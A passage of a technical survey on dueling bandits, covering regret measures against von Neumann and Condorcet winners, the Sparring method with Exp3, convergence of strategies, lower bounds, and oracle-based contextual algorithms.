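The first column is all zeros because all three moves are in the support of w. In the last column, one side of the duel is the learner and the other is its opponent, and a move ties with itself on average.

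Always playing rock does badly on the other two measures, since paper would have won every duel. With the rotation, each move would have had one win, one loss and one tie against the moves played over a complete cycle, for a total of zero. In the middle of a cycle the best move is ahead by 1, so external regret never exceeds 1. But the learner's strategy in each round is a single move, so an opponent who knew the schedule would win every time, and best-response regret is T.

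With random play, no reply has an advantage before the draw, so best-response regret is zero. External regret is not zero, because the three moves will not come up equally often. If rock comes up N(R) times and scissors N(S) times, paper would have won by a total of N(R) − N(S), which has a standard deviation of √(2T/3). External regret is the largest of three such differences. It averages about 0.85√T, or 85 after 10,000 rounds. If the learner draws the two sides independently, the average falls to about 0.60√T. This regret arises because the best move is chosen after the draws are known, not because the learner made a mistake.

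The rotation therefore has lower external regret than the lottery, even though an informed opponent could beat the rotation every time but could never gain an edge over the lottery. If we compute external regret from expected margins instead of actual draws, the lottery's regret is also zero.

### How the measures are ordered

For any sequence of duels, regret against the winner is at most the external regret. Each option a has a total margin by which it would have beaten the options played. External regret is the largest of these totals, and regret against the winner is their average with weights w(a), which cannot exceed the largest. Since regret against the winner is never negative, external regret is never negative either.

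Best-response regret is larger again, because the benchmark may use a different reply in each round, whereas external regret requires one option to serve for all of them. With expected margins throughout,

R_w(T) ≤ R_ext(T) ≤ R_br(T).

Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that best-response regret is an upper bound on the regret against any fixed lottery, including w. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the external regret of the actual draws exceeds best-response regret by at most an amount of order √(T log(K/δ)). A bound on best-response regret therefore also bounds the other two measures, with at most this small added term.

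As the rotation shows, however, low external regret does not guarantee low best-response regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy remark that sparring, in which two bandit algorithms play against each other, achieves best-response regret of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors. But the bound that Dudík and colleagues prove for sparring is on external regret, so it does not imply this result.

The differences become much smaller if there is a Condorcet winner c. Let δ now be the smallest margin by which c beats another option. Each time the learner plays an option other than c, it adds at least δ/2 to the regret against the winner and at most 1/2 to best-response regret, so R_br(T) is at most R_w(T)/δ in expectation. In the toy example of Komiyama and colleagues, c beats three options by 0.2, and those three beat one another in a cycle by 0.8. A learner that always plays one of the three has a regret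 of 0.2T against the winner and an external regret of 0.8T. Under the stronger ranking conditions of Yue and colleagues, c is a best reply to every option and the three measures are equal in expectation. Dudík and colleagues similarly note that their external regret matches the original definition up to constant factors under those conditions.

### Regret against an opponent

Nash regret fits into a similar ordering, but the external regret in it is that of a single player. For a learner that controls only aₜ, this is the reward it would have gained by always playing the best single option against the opponent's actual choices:

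maxₐ Σₜ [P(a,bₜ) − P(aₜ,bₜ)].

Maiti and colleagues show that Nash regret is never larger in expectation than regret against the best option in hindsight. This is because an optimal strategy would have earned at least the value of the game against any sequence of opponents' choices, and the best option in hindsight would have earned at least as much as that strategy. Nash regret is also at most the best-response regret of the learner's own side. The two are equal if the opponent knows the learner's probabilities and always chooses the best reply.

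The gap between Nash regret and external regret can be very large. If the opponent always plays rock and the learner mixes uniformly over T rounds, Nash regret is zero while external regret is about T, because paper would have won every round. This counts against Nash regret if we want a learner to exploit weak opponents.

Maiti and colleagues nevertheless think Nash regret better describes what a self-interested player wants. Their example is rock-paper-scissors. For any learner whose external regret stays below a certain multiple of T against every opponent, there is an opponent that forces external regret of at least order √T but loses to the learner by a total proportional to T. In their analogy, two firms could each have half of a market, but a firm that concentrates on raising its rival's external regret ends up with 25%.

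The choice of measure also affects how slowly regret can grow. Maiti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep external regret to a power of log T, even when each player has only two moves. Zhang proves that a learner who sees the opponent's moves can achieve Nash regret of order log² T in every finite game.

Zhang also mentions earlier work that used a weaker benchmark, the best worst-case payoff of any single option. In rock-paper-scissors this is −1, so a learner that loses every round meets it. In a preference game it equals the game's value only if some option beats or ties every other.

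### Why Nash regret is empty when the learner picks both sides

A dueling bandit has no opponent, because the learner chooses both aₜ and bₜ. If we treat the left side as the learner, its Nash regret is −Σₜ P(aₜ,bₜ). The learner can make this zero by dueling any option against itself, since P(a,a) = 0. This works even if the option is bad and the learner knows nothing about the matrix. Drawing both sides independently from the same mixed strategy p also makes the expected regret zero, because P(p,p) = 0.

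The learner can even make the left side's Nash regret negative by putting a strong option on the left and a weak one on the right. The right side's Nash regret is then positive, since the two always add up to zero.

Regret against a fixed option does not cancel in this way. Compare each side with what it would have earned by always playing some option a. The left side's regret is Σₜ [P(a,bₜ) − P(aₜ,bₜ)] and the right side's is Σₜ [P(a,aₜ) − P(bₜ,aₜ)]. When we add them, the rewards P(aₜ,bₜ) and P(bₜ,aₜ) cancel, and half of what remains is

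Σₜ (P(a,aₜ) + P(a,bₜ))/2,

which is the regret of the dueling bandit against a. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (2024), state this identity with the Condorcet winner as a. It also holds for every other option, so if each side has low external regret as a player, the dueling bandit has low external regret too.

### Which measures force the learner to randomise

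When preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, a learner must randomise in almost every round to keep its best-response regret low. Suppose it fixes its pair of moves in advance. If both moves are the same, the best reply wins by 1. If they are rock and paper, the best reply is paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, so it wins by 1/2 on average. Each predictable pair therefore adds at least 1/2 to the regret, and a learner with best-response regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds can have played at most 200 such pairs.

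Saha and Krishnamurthy use the same game to explain why their formula averages over the learner's draw. If the opponent's reply could depend on the options actually drawn, every learner would have a regret of at least T/2, however well it randomised. The reply therefore has to be based on the learner's probabilities and not on the result of the draw.

Low external regret requires only the right long-run frequencies. There are 2T places in T duels. Let m(a) be the share of them that option a fills. Then

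R_ext(T) = T · maxₐ P(a,m).

If external regret is at most εT, no option beats the mixture m by more than ε, so m is approximately a von Neumann winner, regardless of the order of play. Dudík and colleagues write that a learner whose external regret grows more slowly than T eventually selects actions that no alternative can beat. This is true of the mixture m but not of individual rounds, since the rotation has external regret of at most 1 and plays a beatable move every time. Randomising may still help a learner explore if it doesn't yet know the matrix.

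To avoid regret against the winner, the learner only has to stop playing options that w beats. It may play the remaining ones in any proportion and need not randomise. Nash regret in self-play is an even weaker requirement, because even the worst option scores zero when duelled against itself. If the opponent always finds the best reply, however, Nash regret equals best-response regret and the learner has to randomise.

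The right measure depends on who could take advantage of the learner. A search engine that divides its traffic among several rankings needs to get the shares right over a month, and external regret measures that. If a competitor could see each day's ranking and respond to it, best-response regret would be better.

### Strong and weak regret

All the formulas above for a learner that controls both sides average the margins of the two options. When the benchmark is the Condorcet winner c, this average is known as strong regret. Weak regret counts only the better of the two options:

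R_weak(T) = Σₜ min(P(c,aₜ), P(c,bₜ)).

Strong regret is zero in a round only if the learner plays c against itself, while weak regret is zero whenever c is one of the two options compared. Wang and Ding use binary versions of both, which equal 1 in any round where the regret is not zero. Hilgendorf considers strong regret reasonable when a bad option spoils the pair or when two good options are better than one, as in search results. Saad and colleagues argue that weak regret is closer to what matters in recommendation and advertising, where a user who sees two items often needs only one of them to be good.

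Strong regret has to grow as log T, but weak regret can stay below a constant however many rounds the learner plays. This is because the learner can keep its favourite on one side and explore with the other, which adds no weak regret as long as the favourite is c. Saad and colleagues give an algorithm whose weak regret is at most of order K/δ, where δ is again the smallest margin of c. They prove that this bound is the best possible in some cases where c beats the others by more than they beat one another. If c wins only narrowly but the other options lose heavily among themselves, a second algorithm that looks for those heavy defeats has a better guarantee. Weak regret is a minimum rather than a sum, so the identity that splits regret between the two sides fails, and methods that treat the duel as two separate bandit problems need changes.

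With w in place of c, weak regret becomes almost meaningless in a cycle, because a round has zero regret whenever either of its options is in the support of w. The definitions in Hilgendorf's thesis allow weak regret to be measured against w, but its bounds on weak regret are for the Borda winner and for options with numerical utilities.

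## Sparring: two bandit algorithms played against each other

The regret of a dueling bandit against any fixed option is half the sum of the regrets that its two sides would have as separate players. This suggests using two ordinary bandit algorithms, one to pick the left option and one to pick the right, and rewarding each according to the result of the duel. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) introduced this method and called it Sparring.

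### The proposal and its missing proof

Each round has three steps:

1. The left algorithm picks an option and the right algorithm picks an option, neither knowing the other's choice.
2. The two options duel.
3. The algorithm whose option won receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0.

Neither algorithm learns which option the other chose. Each has the same interface as in the slot-machine problem, so any existing bandit algorithm can be used.

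Ailon and colleagues assumed that each option has a hidden average utility between 0 and 1, and that the margin between two options is the difference between their utilities. This rules out cycles. Even so, they could not prove a regret bound for Sparring and presented it as a heuristic. A proof is hard because each algorithm's chance of winning depends on the other's choices, which change as the other learns. They thought both algorithms might get stuck on poor options in some cases. They also saw reason for optimism, because the more often one algorithm plays the best option, the more the other's task resembles an ordinary bandit problem.

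"Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits" does prove regret bounds for two less symmetrical methods, Doubler and MultiSBM. Doubler divides the rounds into blocks that double in length. Within a block, the left side draws at random from the options that the right side played in the previous block, and only the right side learns. The right side therefore faces the same distribution of opponents throughout the block, but the regret can be larger by a factor of log T. MultiSBM avoids this factor by running K bandit algorithms, one for each possible left option. The algorithm for the current left option picks the right option, which becomes the left option in the next round.

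In the experiments, Sparring had lower regret than both of these methods and two earlier algorithms in all 16 scenarios. Each scenario had six options and up to 32,000 rounds, and one scenario used the six retrieval functions. But every scenario had a best option, so the experiments did not test Sparring on cycles that leave no best option.

Ailon and colleagues also stated, without giving the analysis, that Sparring works if both algorithms have guarantees for adversarial rewards. Such rewards can change from round to round in any way, even in response to the algorithm's earlier choices.

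### Why ordinary bandit algorithms are risky partners

UCB (upper confidence bound) and Thompson sampling, the two most popular bandit algorithms, have no such guarantee. UCB plays the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its average reward. Thompson sampling draws an average reward for each option from a probability distribution updated on past rewards, then plays the option with the highest draw. Both rely on past average rewards, which can be misleading when the opponent's choices change.

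Suppose option X wins 70% of its duels against a weak opponent and 50% against a strong one, while option Y wins 60% and 40%. X is better by ten percentage points against either opponent. But if the algorithm tries Y mostly against the weak opponent and X mostly against the strong one, Y will have the better record, about 60% to X's 50%.

Zimmert and Seldin (2021), in *Tsallis-INF*, tested this kind of situation over ten million rounds. The gap between the best option and the others stayed fixed, but the level of rewards switched between high and low, with each phase 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the algorithms designed for adversarial rewards were hardly affected. Zimmert and Seldin concluded that UCB and Thompson sampling are unsuitable for sparring. The experiment shows that they can fail when the level of rewards shifts,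 but the schedule of shifts was artificial, and a real sparring partner might not produce shifts that harmful.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*. They had algorithms play against copies of themselves in a game with two moves for each player and a mixed equilibrium, and they adjusted the payoffs to the number of rounds, T. UCB's regret grew roughly in proportion to T, while the regret of Exp3, an algorithm for adversarial rewards, grew roughly as √T. The game's payoffs do not form a preference matrix, so this is still not a test of a dueling bandit.

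Another weakness of UCB is that it does not randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who could predict its moves would win every round, giving UCB a total reward of −T over T rounds. Against any sequence of opposing moves, the total rewards from always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors add up to zero. At least one of these would therefore have earned zero or more, so UCB's regret would be at least T. A sparring partner is not designed to exploit UCB in this way, but *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes how two UCB-type players that choose independently and without randomising can repeat the same moves and circle around the equilibrium.

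Randomising is not enough either, since Thompson sampling randomises and O'Donoghue and colleagues found that it "fails catastrophically" in zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. They also showed that a variant of UCB does well against any opponent if it sees the opponent's moves and uses them to estimate the whole payoff matrix. The problem therefore comes from treating a changing opponent as a fixed slot machine, not from using optimistic estimates.

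### Exp3

Exp3 stands for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". Peter Auer and colleagues published it in 2002. It works with losses, so let the loss be 1 if the algorithm's option lost the duel and 0 if it won. For each option a, Exp3 keeps an estimate L(a) of the total loss that a would have had if the algorithm had played it in every round so far. All the estimates start at zero. In each round t, the algorithm does the following:

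1. It gives each option the probability pₜ(a) = exp(−ηL(a)) / Σ_b exp(−ηL(b)).
2. It draws an option aₜ from these probabilities, plays it and observes the loss ℓₜ.
3. It adds ℓₜ/pₜ(aₜ) to L(aₜ) and leaves the other estimates unchanged.

The positive number η is the learning rate, which controls how strongly the probabilities respond to losses. Dividing by the probability in step 3 is called importance weighting. If the algorithm plays an option a tenth of the time, it observes only about a tenth of that option's losses, so it counts each of them ten times. The estimate grows by ℓ/pₜ(a) with probability pₜ(a) and by zero otherwise, so its average increase is ℓ, the option's actual loss.

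The original version also played a uniformly random option occasionally. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, credit Gilles Stoltz with noticing in 2005 that the random play is unnecessary. Their regret proof for a constant learning rate tracks the sum W = Σₐ exp(−ηL(a)), which starts at K.

1. In round t, W changes by the factor Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(−ηℓ̂ₜ(a)), where ℓ̂ₜ(a) is the amount added to L(a). Because exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, this factor is at most 1 − ηℓₜ + η²ℓₜ²/(2pₜ(aₜ)).
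2. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the logarithm of W falls over the whole run by at least ηΣₜℓₜ − (η²/2)Σₜ ℓₜ²/pₜ(aₜ).
3. But W can never be smaller than any one of its terms, so its final value is at least exp(−ηL(a)) for every option a. Therefore Σₜℓₜ − L(a) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2)Σₜ ℓₜ²/pₜ(aₜ).
4. Now take averages over the algorithm's draws. L(a) becomes the true total loss of a, and each term of the last sum becomes at most Σₐ pₜ(a)/pₜ(a) = K.

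The expected regret against any fixed option is therefore at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2. A high learning rate η makes the algorithm respond too strongly to noise, and a low one makes it slow to drop bad options. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), where it equals √(2KT ln K). If T is unknown, a learning rate that falls as 1/√t increases the bound only by a factor of √2.

The proof requires only that the losses of all options in a round do not depend on the algorithm's draw in that round, so an option's losses need not have a fixed average. Sparring meets this requirement because the two sides choose independently. Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning* that an algorithm that saw the losses of all K options in every round would improve on Exp3's bound only by a factor of √K.

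### Three rounds on a cycle

Take the earlier cycle with margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whose von Neumann winner is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). Two copies of Exp3 with η = 0.3 might begin like this:

| Round | Left plays | Right plays | Duel won by | Left's next probabilities | Right's next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 |
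| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.21, 0.53, 0.26 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 |

In round 1 the left side loses with option 1, which had probability 1/3, so it adds 1/(1/3) = 3 to L(1). The weight of option 1 becomes exp(−0.3 × 3) = 0.41, while the other two keep a weight of 1. Dividing by the total of 2.41 gives the probabilities in the table. The right side won, so it adds no loss and its probabilities stay the same.

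In round 2 the right side loses with option 3 and makes the same correction. In round 3 the left side loses with option 3, which had probability 0.42, and adds 1/0.42 = 2.4 to L(3). The larger L(3) lowers option 3's probability on the left, so option 1's rises from 0.17 to 0.21 even though the left side did not play option 1.

Both sides end up fairly close to the von Neumann winner, but after three duels this is luck. A learning rate of 0.3 suits a run of about eight rounds. For 10,000 rounds the formula gives 0.0086, and at that rate a single loss hardly changes the probabilities.

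### Adding the two regrets

Each side now has a guarantee as a separate player. A loss of 1 instead of 0 corresponds to a duel outcome of −1 instead of +1, so a regret in margins is twice the regret in losses. For every option a, therefore, the following two bounds hold on average over the draws:

- left: Σₜ [P(a,bₜ) − P(aₜ,bₜ)] ≤ 2√(2KT ln K)
- right: Σₜ [P(a,aₜ) − P(bₜ,aₜ)] ≤ 2√(2KT ln K)

Because P(bₜ,aₜ) = −P(aₜ,bₜ), a property called skew-symmetry, the margins of the duels that took place cancel when we add the two lines, as in the previous section. Half of what remains is the dueling bandit's regret against a:

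Σₜ (P(a,aₜ) + P(a,bₜ))/2 ≤ 2√(2KT ln K).

This bound holds for any preference matrix, with or without cycles. For six options and a million rounds, it is about 9,300. Saha and Gaillard's log T bound for the six retrieval functions is slightly higher, at about 11,400, even though it uses the actual margins. Over ten million rounds, however, the Exp3 bound rises to about 29,300, while a bound of order log T grows only slightly.

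The calculation bounds the average regret against each option separately. External regret is measured against whichever option turns out best in a particular run, which depends partly on luck. Plain Exp3's regret varies too much between runs for a strong guarantee about any single run, because a loss on a rarely played option produces a huge estimate. A variant called Exp3.P mixes in some uniform play and adds a small bonus to every option's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for options it is less likely to play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that its regret is at most 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, for rewards between 0 and 1.

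Dudík and colleagues gave the first detailed proof for sparring. They used an algorithm related to Exp3.P that can also use context. For K fixed options and no context, they proved that external regret is at most of order √(KT ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound holds even if an adversary changes the preference matrix in every round.

### The average strategy approximates the winner

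The earlier argument that low external regret makes the mixture of options played an approximate von Neumann winner also applies to the probabilities from which the two sides drew. Let w̄ be the average of all the mixed strategies that both sides used over T rounds. Dividing the regret bound by T shows that, on average over runs, no option beats w̄ by more than

ε = 2√(2K ln K / T).

So w̄ is approximately a von Neumann winner. With three options, about 10,500 rounds are enough for ε = 0.05, and about 264,000, or 25 times as many, are enough for ε = 0.01.

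One side's average strategy also works on its own. Ito and colleagues note that the duality gap between the two sides' expected average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. In a preference game, this gap is the margin by which the left average loses to its best reply plus the corresponding margin for the right average. Neither margin can be negative, so each is at most the gap, which is at most 2ε.

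The regret analysis of sparring also proves that a von Neumann winner exists, without relying on the minimax theorem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the low regret of bandit algorithms to prove that theorem. For preference matrices, sparring produces mixtures that lose by a margin that shrinks to zero as T grows. Some sequence of these mixtures approaches a limit, and the limit loses to no option, so it is a von Neumann winner.

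### The strategy in the last round may be far from the winner

Even after a long run, Sparring's final probabilities can be far from the von Neumann winner when the options form a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both copies of Exp3 start with equal weights, which is already the von Neumann winner, and then drift away from it.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ w(a) ln(w(a)/p(a)), measures how far a strategy p is from the winner w. It is zero only if the two are the same. Random losses change each side's probabilities, and because w ties with every option, the duels don't on average move them back towards w. When the learning rate η is small, each round adds about η²/2 to the expected divergence, averaged over the two sides. With η tuned to T, the total after T rounds is (ln 3)/3, or about 0.37, however large T is. For comparison, a strategy that plays rock 70% of the time, paper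 20% and scissors 10% has a divergence of 0.32, and paper beats it by a margin of 0.6.

This matters for best-response regret, which measures each round's strategy separately. If typical strategies stay a fixed distance from the winner, best-response regret grows in proportion to T. That casts doubt on Saha and Krishnamurthy's remark that sparring achieves √(KT), at least for this version of Exp3 and matrices with cycles.

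Other algorithms share this problem with Exp3. In *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020) studied competitive games with two moves per player. They proved that for a broad class of algorithms with the best possible regret rate, the mixed strategies cannot converge to an equilibrium with probability one. They attribute this to the players responding to each other's randomly drawn moves rather than to the probabilities used to draw them.

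Other algorithms do make the current strategies converge, but more slowly than the average strategies can. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, considered players who see only their own moves and payoffs. The duality gap of the average strategies can shrink as T^(−1/2) over T rounds, but no algorithm can guarantee that the root-mean-square gap of the current strategies shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) in every game. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds the gap would be 0.01 for the average strategies and 0.1 for the current ones.

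The reason is that once one player mixes almost perfectly, the other player's moves all earn nearly the same, so that player can hardly learn which to use more. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) points out that neither of Fiegel and colleagues' own methods fully reached this rate under the intended conditions. One needed the players to coordinate, and the other had guarantees only near a number of rounds chosen in advance.

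Fiegel and colleagues add that the obstacle disappears if the players can observe each other's moves, because they can then estimate the payoff matrix directly. A dueling bandit algorithm observes both options in every duel, so the slow rate comes from hiding each sparring algorithm's choices from the other, not from the dueling bandit problem itself.

The simplest remedy is to play the average strategy. Fiegel and colleagues let both players keep learning in a shrinking share of the rounds and play their current average strategies in the rest. If the share in round t is x, learning adds at most about x to the regret per round, and the average, based on about xt learning rounds, is off by about 1/√(xt). These amounts are equal when x = t^(−1/3). Best-response regret then grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the dependence on K. An average is easy to store when a strategy is a list of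 K probabilities, but Fiegel and colleagues note that it is much less clear how to average strategies represented by neural networks.

### Why external regret cannot beat √T when the winner is mixed

Regret can grow as slowly as log T when one option beats all others, but when the winner is a mixture of options, no algorithm can guarantee external regret below order √T, even if every duel is lopsided. Comparing two nearly identical matrices shows why.

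In both matrices, option 2 beats option 3 by 0.5 and option 3 beats option 1 by 0.5. Option 1 beats option 2 by 0.5 + ε in the first matrix and by 0.5 − ε in the second. The formula for three-option cycles gives option 3 a probability of about 1/3 + 0.44ε in the first and 1/3 − 0.44ε in the second, so the two von Neumann winners differ by order ε.

No mixture m does well on both matrices. Suppose that no option beats m by more than d in either of them. Three of these conditions are enough:

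- option 1, first matrix: (0.5 + ε)m(2) − 0.5m(3) ≤ d
- option 2, second matrix: 0.5m(3) − (0.5 − ε)m(1) ≤ d
- option 3, either matrix: 0.5m(1) − 0.5m(2) ≤ d

Adding them cancels nearly every term and leaves ε(m(1) + m(2)) ≤ 3d. Any mixture close to either winner gives options 1 and 2 a total of about 2/3, so d is at least about 0.22ε. Whatever mixture the learner plays, its external regret is at least about 0.22εT on one of the two matrices.

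To avoid this, the learner would have to find out which matrix it faces, and only duels between options 1 and 2 can help with that. Suppose T = 10,000 and ε = 0.005. Option 1 then wins 75.25% of these duels in the first matrix and 74.75% in the second. Even if the learner uses all 10,000 rounds on this pair, the observed share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.5-point difference. The best possible test is wrong about 28% of the time. So on at least one of the matrices, the learner has at least a 28% chance of a regret of about 11 or more.

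If T is four times as large, we can halve ε and the test is exactly as unreliable as before. But εT doubles, and so does the regret, which means the regret grows as √T. The constant in this example is about 0.03, far below the one in the upper bound for Exp3.

A Condorcet winner is easier to learn than a mixed winner because the learner only needs to know which option in each pair is more likely to win. If one option beats another 75% of the time, this soon becomes clear. The weights of a mixed winner depend on the exact size of each margin, and after T duels a margin is still uncertain by about 1/√T.

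A different hard case shows why the regret must grow with K. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi consider an ordinary bandit problem with K coins, all fair except one, which has an advantage of about √(K/T). Some coin gets at most T/K tosses, too few to reveal such an advantage, so the regret is at least √(KT)/20 in the worst case. Ailon and colleagues observe that a lower bound of the same order applies to dueling bandits, because a dueling bandit algorithm can solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret. The worst-case regret of Sparring with Exp3 is therefore within a factor of about √(ln K) of the best possible, and newer algorithms such as Tsallis-INF remove that factor.

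These are worst cases, and some games with mixed equilibria are easier. In the game that Ito and colleagues used to compare algorithms, the equilibrium gets closer to a pure strategy as T grows, and Tsallis-INF's regret is only about T^(1/3). The lower bound also depends on how regret is measured. In both of the matrices above, all three options are in the winner's support, so a learner has zero regret against the winner whatever it plays.

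## Contexts and very large sets of policies

A search engine usually has some information before it picks a ranking, such as the query or the type of device. In a bandit problem this information is called the context, and the best option may depend on it. The learner then needs a rule for choosing an option in each context, and there can be far more rules than options.

### Policies that duel one another

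Dudík and colleagues assume that in each round, a context x and a preference matrix P are drawn together from a fixed distribution. The learner sees the context but not the matrix, and picks two options to duel. A policy π assigns an option π(x) to every context x. The learner has a set Π of policies to consider, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and |Π| is the number of policies in the set.

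Policies can duel too. Draw a context and a matrix, and let the options that the two policies choose fight it out. The average margin is

M(π,ρ) = E[P(π(x), ρ(x))].

M is a preference matrix over policies instead of options, and M(ρ,π) = −M(π,ρ). The earlier existence proof therefore applies unchanged, so some distribution W over policies beats or ties every policy in Π. W is the contextual von Neumann winner. The learner uses it by drawing a policy from W in each round and following that policy.

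Suppose half of all searches come from phones and half from desktops, and there are three rankings with these margins:

| | Phone | Desktop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C over A | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Ranking A beats the other two on phones, and B beats the other two on desktops. If Π contains only the three policies that ignore the device, they form a cycle with equal margins, and W gives each a probability of 1/3. If Π contains all nine ways of assigning a ranking to each device, the policy "A on phones, B on desktops" beats the other eight, so W gives it a probability of 1. This policy beats the equal lottery by 0.27 on phones and 0.13 on desktops, an average of 0.2.

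The winner's guarantee thus covers only the policies in Π and holds only on average over contexts. If Π contains every possible rule, the winner also plays a von Neumann winner within each context, but with just three options and 20 contexts there are already about 3.5 billion rules. Dudík and colleagues think a Condorcet winner is even less likely among a large and varied set of policies than among options, though the example shows that enlarging Π can also create one.

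### SparringEXP4.P: a weight for every policy

The simplest approach would be to treat each policy as an option and use Sparring with Exp3, but the regret bound would then grow with the square root of |Π|. SparringEXP4.P avoids this by sparring two copies of Exp4.P, a relative of Exp3 that keeps a weight for every policy. Each copy does the following in every round:

1. It adds up the weights of the policies that recommend each option in the current context. Apart from a little uniform exploration, these totals determine the option's probability.
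2. It draws an option, which duels the other copy's option.
3. It divides the result by the option's probability, as Exp3 does, and credits it to every policy that recommended the option.

One duel therefore provides information about all the policies that agree with the choice, even if there are millions of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the external regret against the best policy in Π is at most of order

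√(KT ln(|Π|/δ)).

The expression depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. If 100 bits are enough to describe any policy, Π can contain about 10³⁰ policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 69. With three options, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the expression is then about 15,000, ignoring constants.

As with Sparring, the proof adds the two copies' regrets, and the bound holds against an adversary, who can now choose the contexts as well as the matrices. Averaging one copy's policy weights over m rounds also gives an approximate von Neumann winner, which no policy beats by more than order √(K ln(|Π|/δ)/m).

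The difficulty is computational. SparringEXP4.P needs time and memory proportional to |Π|, and no computer can store 10³⁰ weights.

### Compressing the game

Ordinary classification software searches equally large sets of rules, and it finds a good decision tree without listing every possible tree. Dudík and colleagues model such software as a classification oracle, which takes a list of contexts, with a loss for each option in each context, and returns the policy in Π with the lowest total loss. This is an idealisation, because real software often finds a good policy rather than the best one.

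Their two oracle-based algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, start with the same three steps:

1. **Explore.** For m rounds, the learner picks both options uniformly at random and records the context, the options and the result r, which is +1 or −1.
2. **Estimate.** For each recorded round, it forms a K × K matrix with K²r in the cell of the pair that duelled and zeros elsewhere. Each pair has a probability of 1/K², so the factor K² makes the estimate correct on average. With three options, a win of A over C puts a 9 in one cell, although no true margin exceeds 1. Such errors average out over many rounds.
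3. **Compress.** It describes each policy only by the options it would choose in the m recorded contexts.

Averaging over the recorded rounds estimates M(π,ρ) for any two policies π and ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all |Π|² estimates are within order K√(ln(|Π|/δ)/m) of the true values.

The compression works because the estimates depend only on which options a policy chooses in the recorded contexts. Let v_π be a list of mK numbers, with 1/√m for the option that π chooses in each recorded context and 0 for every other option. Let B be the large matrix with the m estimated matrices along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimate of M(π,ρ) is then v_πᵀ B v_ρ. With 1,000 recorded rounds and three options, each list has 3,000 numbers, however many policies there are.

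A mixture of policies corresponds to a weighted average of their lists. Apart from the factor 1/√m, it contains the probability of each option in each recorded context. The remaining task is to solve the game

max_w min_u wᵀBu,

where w and u can be any lists that mixtures of policies produce. Describing all such lists would be hard, but the oracle can find the best reply to any given opponent u. The learner only has to enter, as the cost of each option in each recorded context, minus its estimated margin against u.

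### SparringFPL and ProjectedGD

SparringFPL solves the compressed game by letting two simulated players spar on the recorded data, without any new duels. Both use "follow the perturbed leader", a method by Kalai and Vempala. Each of its N steps works like this:

1. The first player computes what each option would have cost, in total, against all of the second player's earlier choices.
2. It adds a random amount to each cost.
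3. The oracle returns the policy with the lowest total cost, and the first player uses it.
4. The second player does the same against the first player's earlier choices.

The result is an equal mixture of the first player's N policies. The random amounts make each player hard to predict, as the random draws do in Exp3.

ProjectedGD instead improves a single mixture w by gradient steps:

1. The oracle finds the policy u that does best against w.
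2. The algorithm moves w a small distance in the direction Bu, which improves its result against u.
3. The new list usually doesn't correspond to any mixture of policies, so an inner loop looks for a mixture close to it. Each pass of the loop uses the oracle to find a policy in the right direction and shifts the mixture slightly towards it.

The result is the average of all the mixtures w.

Both algorithms need on the order of K² ln(|Π|/δ)/ε² exploration rounds to find a mixture that no policy beats by more than ε. SparringFPL needs on the order of K⁶ ln(|Π|/δ)/ε⁴ oracle calls. ProjectedGD needs on the order of K⁸/ε⁴, regardless of the number of policies, so it needs fewer calls when K² is smaller than ln(|Π|/δ). For the 100-bit policies above, that is the case with up to eight options, ignoring constants.

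Both algorithms are efficient in the sense that the computation they need grows only polynomially, but the amount is still enormous. In the analysis of ProjectedGD, the outer and inner loops each have 36K⁴/ε² steps. With three options and ε = 0.1, that is 291,600 steps per loop and about 85 billion oracle calls in total. This is a worst-case analysis, and far fewer calls might be enough in practice, but Dudík and colleagues didn't test either algorithm experimentally.

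### Why the regret grows as T^(2/3)

To use either algorithm over T rounds, the learner explores for m rounds, computes the mixture, and plays it on both sides for the rest of the run. The regret has two parts:

- Exploration costs at most 1 per round, so at most m in total.
- Afterwards the mixture loses by up to order K√(ln(|Π|/δ)/m) per round, which adds up to T times that amount.

A larger m increases the first part of the regret and reduces the second. The two parts are equal when m is of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln(|Π|/δ))^(1/3), and the total regret is then of the same order. With this choice of m, the number of oracle calls grows as T^(4/3) for both algorithms.

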